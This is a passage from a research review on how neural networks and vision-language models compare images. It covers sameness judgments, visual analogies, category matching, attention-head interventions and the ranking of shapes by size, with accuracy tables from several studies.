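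To see what happens when a stage is missing, the researchers trained transformers from random weights on a limited set of shape and colour combinations. One extra objective pushed the network to encode shape and colour separately, and another pushed it to follow the stages in order, attending first within objects and then between them.

| Task | Extra objective | New images, familiar combinations | New combinations |
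|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | None | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Two objects | Separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Two objects | Staged attention | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Two pairs | None | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Two pairs | Separate shape and colour | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Two pairs | Staged attention | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Two pairs | Both | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either objective was enough for comparing two objects, but comparing relations required both. The remedies do not completely isolate the stages, because the attention objective also affects how early layers gather information about each object. A transformer pretrained with DINO, an earlier version of DINOv2, did not show the two-stage sequence on the harder task.

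### Rendered objects

"Realistic" can mean that the objects are computer renderings of three-dimensional models, that two photographs show the same physical object, or that they show members of the same category. The correct answer depends on the definition. Photographs of two different red mugs should count as "different" if the question is about the object and "same" if it is about the category.

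Tartaglini and colleagues began with 1,024 rendered images of two objects on a table. They varied the camera angle and turned each object independently, so two copies of an object rarely matched pixel for pixel. The CLIP transformers had trained only on exact matches between flat images, yet their median accuracy was 80% to 90% without further training. No ResNet generalized reliably. The 16 objects also differed in colour and texture, so this test did not require comparing shapes.

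*Two Computational Approaches to Visual Analogy* (Ichien, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used rendered cars to test a relation other than sameness. For example, given a sedan and its door, then an SUV, the task was to choose which of four pictures completed the analogy. The wrong options showed the wrong region, the wrong car, or both. The 79 human participants averaged 61% correct, compared with 25% for guessing.

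A Siamese network and a relation network trained on 27,000 such analogies scored 38% and 56% on the problems that people had solved. A third model, called PCM, had learned only to label the parts of a car and to recognize its type. It describes each picture by the type of car and the share of the picture that each of 13 parts occupies. It then chooses the option D for which the change from C to D is most similar in direction to the change from A to B.

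An example with made-up numbers shows why this works. Four numbers represent each picture: the shares taken up by the door and by everything else, and one number each for "sedan" and "SUV".

| Picture | Description | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A, sedan | (0.2, 0.8, 1, 0) | |
| B, sedan's door | (0.9, 0.1, 1, 0) | A to B: (0.7, −0.7, 0, 0) |
| C, SUV | (0.25, 0.75, 0, 1) | |
| D, SUV's door | (0.85, 0.15, 0, 1) | C to D: (0.6, −0.6, 0, 0) |
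| D, sedan's door | (0.9, 0.1, 1, 0) | C to D: (0.65, −0.65, 1, −1) |

The SUV's door gives a change in the same direction as the change from A to B, with a cosine similarity of 1. The sedan's door adds a change of car type, which lowers the similarity to 0.54.

PCM also scored 61%, without any training on analogies. Like the participants, it did better when the two cars faced the same way, when the regions were whole parts, and when the regions were visible in the picture of the whole car. The trained networks fully reproduced only the effect of orientation. But PCM had an advantage, because its description contains the two properties that distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones. Ichien and colleagues also chose PCM's image size partly by how well it did on these same problems. The results show that comparing good descriptions can be enough for this task, but not how a network would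 learn which descriptions to use.

### Photographs of the same object

*Same or Not?* (Marsili, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. Its dataset, TWIN, contains 561,000 pairs of photographs of household objects, and the task is to judge whether both photographs in a pair show the same object. For the "different" pairs, people selected lookalikes, such as two white vases with slightly different outlines, and an image generator produced more lookalikes.

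The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, by rewarding correct answers. They then tested it on new household objects and on five other kinds of photograph, all with a chance accuracy of 50%.

| Pairs of photographs | Qwen2.5-VL before | Qwen2.5-VL after | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New household objects | 70.4% | 88.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
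| Retail products | 54.5% | 79.9% | 92.2% | 95.0% |
| Landmarks | 79.5% | 80.8% | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| Artworks | 81.6% | 85.4% | 82.6% | 86.3% |
| Bird species | 84.0% | 92.5% | 84.1% | 91.7% |
| Animal and plant species | 74.4% | 92.7% | 88.3% | 94.3% |

The last two rows test species, which are categories, but training on individual objects still helped. The lookalikes were generated images, so a model could improve on the household test by learning to spot generated images. The large gains on products and species make it unlikely that this explains most of the improvement. A smaller, 1-billion-parameter model gained less and became worse at comparing animals and plants.

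GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, now several generations old, already did well on these pairs. Keeping track of several comparisons was harder, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 71.2% when it had to count how many of three household objects matched a fourth.

### Photographs of the same category

In one experiment, Tong and Pehlevan trained a perceptron to classify whether two different photographs belonged to the same category. The photographs came from CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 tiny images in 100 categories. The perceptron received features extracted from them by VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, whose weights the researchers kept fixed. The perceptron was not given the category names, and the researchers tested it on categories absent from its training.

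Richer networks generally needed fewer training categories, as in the simpler tasks, but the richest one did worst. Tong and Pehlevan suggest that it fitted individual training photographs too closely. With random symbols, every "same" pair is an exact match, so there is little else to learn. Photographs in a category share some features by accident, such as a blue background, and a network that changes its hidden units a lot can become tuned to these features. The experiment does not test this explanation directly.

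The result concerns the perceptron more than the whole system. VGG-19 had already been trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet, which includes tigers and beavers, also CIFAR-100 categories. Some of the held-out categories may therefore have been new only to the perceptron. The perceptron's weights again resembled the parallel and antiparallel patterns from the symbol task, so the same method of comparison also works on features from photographs.

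### Comparing two images in a vision-language model

A vision-language model usually encodes each image separately and passes the results to a language model as a sequence of vectors called tokens. A comparison between images then has to happen in the language model, where tokens of the second image can attend to those of the first.

In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) traced this comparison in several open models. The first image had one marked location, and the model had to choose the matching location from four in the second. The match was an exact copy of a squiggle in one task, the same point photographed from a different view in another, and the corresponding point on another object of the same category in a third. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

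| Match | Model's answer | Answer decoded from internal activity | Attention ratio | Loss when attention is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a squiggle | 41% | 64% | 10.4 | 17 points |
| Same point, new view | 77% | 80% | 1.9 | 32 points |
| Same part, another object | 44% | 43% | 1.3 | 2 points |

The decoded answer comes from a simple classifier applied to the activity at the position where the model gives its answer. The attention ratio compares how strongly the correct option and the wrong ones attend to the marked location, averaged over 32 attention heads. To test these heads, Zhang kept the total attention they sent to the first image but spread it evenly over that image. This lowered accuracy on the first two tasks far more than the same change to other heads did.

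The model fails for different reasons when matching copies and when matching categories. With copied squiggles, the heads clearly distinguish the right option and the result reaches the answer position, but the model does not use it. Strengthening or removing the decoded signal left the answers almost unchanged. With objects of the same category, the tokens of the two images contain enough information to match many of the points, but the heads compare them only weakly.

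Zhang then trained only the parts of these 32 heads that determine where they attend, using 2,000 category examples. Accuracy on the category task rose from 43% to 71%. Training random heads in the same layers gave 68%, so this result is little evidence that the chosen heads are special. For stronger evidence, Zhang trained a small adapter across all layers, which reached 79%, and copied only the 32 heads' new attention into the original model. This reproduced 35% to 51% of the improvement, while copying random heads' attention reproduced almost none.

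Names may let a model avoid visual comparison. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models matched shapes by learned labels, as in "REF is a brick and Choice D is a brick". After the researchers taught models arbitrary names for unfamiliar shapes, accuracy on them caught up with that on familiar ones. Zhang also found higher accuracy for shapes with names, but the gap between what the model answered and what a classifier could decode was about the same with or without names. Names therefore help a model answer, but the lack of a name does not explain why it fails to use a comparison it has made. Names cannot help much with TWIN's lookalikes, such as two white vases, because both objects have the same name.

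### Ordering objects by a visible property

In 2025, some models could not reliably make even a single spatial comparison. *CIVET* (2025) found that LLaVA-NeXT, an older open model, was close to chance at picking the nearest object. *CompareBench* (Cai, 2025) tested nine closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 1,200 comparisons of quantity, size, space and time. The models did well overall but made errors in all four areas.

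In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to rank several shapes by size and then scored every pair in the ranking. The results depended strongly on how much the two shapes in a pair differed in size.

| Model | Difference 0.05–0.10 | Difference 0.10–0.20 | Difference 0.20 or more | Predicted for 0.10–0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 95.6% | 99.8% | 96.8% |
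| GPT-5.4-mini | 80.0% | 93.4% | 99.5% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 79.3% | 91.8% | 99.3% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3-VL (30 billion) | 71.6% | 84.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% |
| InternVL3.5 (38 billion) | 67.5% | 84.2% | 97.5% | 81.8% |

The last column applies the formula for comparing two noisy ranks, Φ(d/σ), to the sizes. The calculation uses the middle of each range as the typical difference, so d doubles from 0.075 to 0.15, and assumes constant noise. The predictions are within about 3 percentage points of the measured values, so the errors look much like those of a learner that compares noisy estimates of the sizes.

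This resembles the symbolic distance effect but may have a simpler cause, since the sizes are visible and similar sizes are harder to tell apart. Filling the shapes with grey improved accuracy most on pairs close in size, as expected if perception were limiting accuracy.

Chen and colleagues argue that models often perceive objects correctly but lose track of which object their words refer to. Numbering the shapes in a counting task raised accuracy by 6 to 17.5 percentage points, which fits this view. The clock results are more ambiguous. Adding numbers to the dials improved the ordering of clocks by 8.5 to 25 points, but it also helped most models read each clock. For Claude Opus 4.7, the share of stated times that were correct to within five minutes rose from 10.6% to 28.6%. Much of the trouble with ordering clocks therefore came from misreading them.

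Asking for one comparison at a time can also help. In *RoboReason* (2026), models usually ordered objects by depth or from left to right at least as well with separate pairwise comparisons as with all the objects at once. They were much better at ordering video frames by time when they saw all the frames together. A pair of frames may leave out the events that show which came first.

### Mechanisms tested so far

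Researchers have looked for only some of the mechanisms from the small tasks in pretrained vision models, and most of that work concerns sameness.

| Mechanism in the small tasks | Evidence from pretrained models on images |
|---|---|
| A separate step that compares items | Interventions support it in vision transformers (Lepori and colleagues) and in vision-language models (Zhang) |
| Internal codes for "same" and "different" | Found in fine-tuned vision transformers; not tested in the vision-language models |
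| Parallel and antiparallel weights, and the effect of richness | Tested only in a perceptron that received VGG-19 features (Tong and Pehlevan) |
| A single direction for rank | Not tested for size or another visible property |
| The conjunctivity factor | Not measured |
| Errors around a reversed pair | Not tested with images |
| The geometry of rule manifolds | Measured on SimplifiedRPM, but not in vision-language models |

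The closest work on rank is about spatial position. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could decode the spatial order of objects from the image encoder's output almost perfectly. This information was spread across both background and object tokens. Lepori and colleagues likewise found that objects attended increasingly to background patches in later layers. Looking for a rank code only in the object tokens could therefore miss it.

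Position and size are both visible in the image, so none of these ordering tests requires transitive inference. For a stricter test, researchers could show a vision-language model photographs of unfamiliar objects in pairs that are adjacent in a ranking, tell it which object in each pair ranks higher, and then ask about pairs it has not seen together. With an open model, they could also estimate the conjunctivity factor, though they would have to average over many sets of objects because some pairs of photographs are more similar than others.
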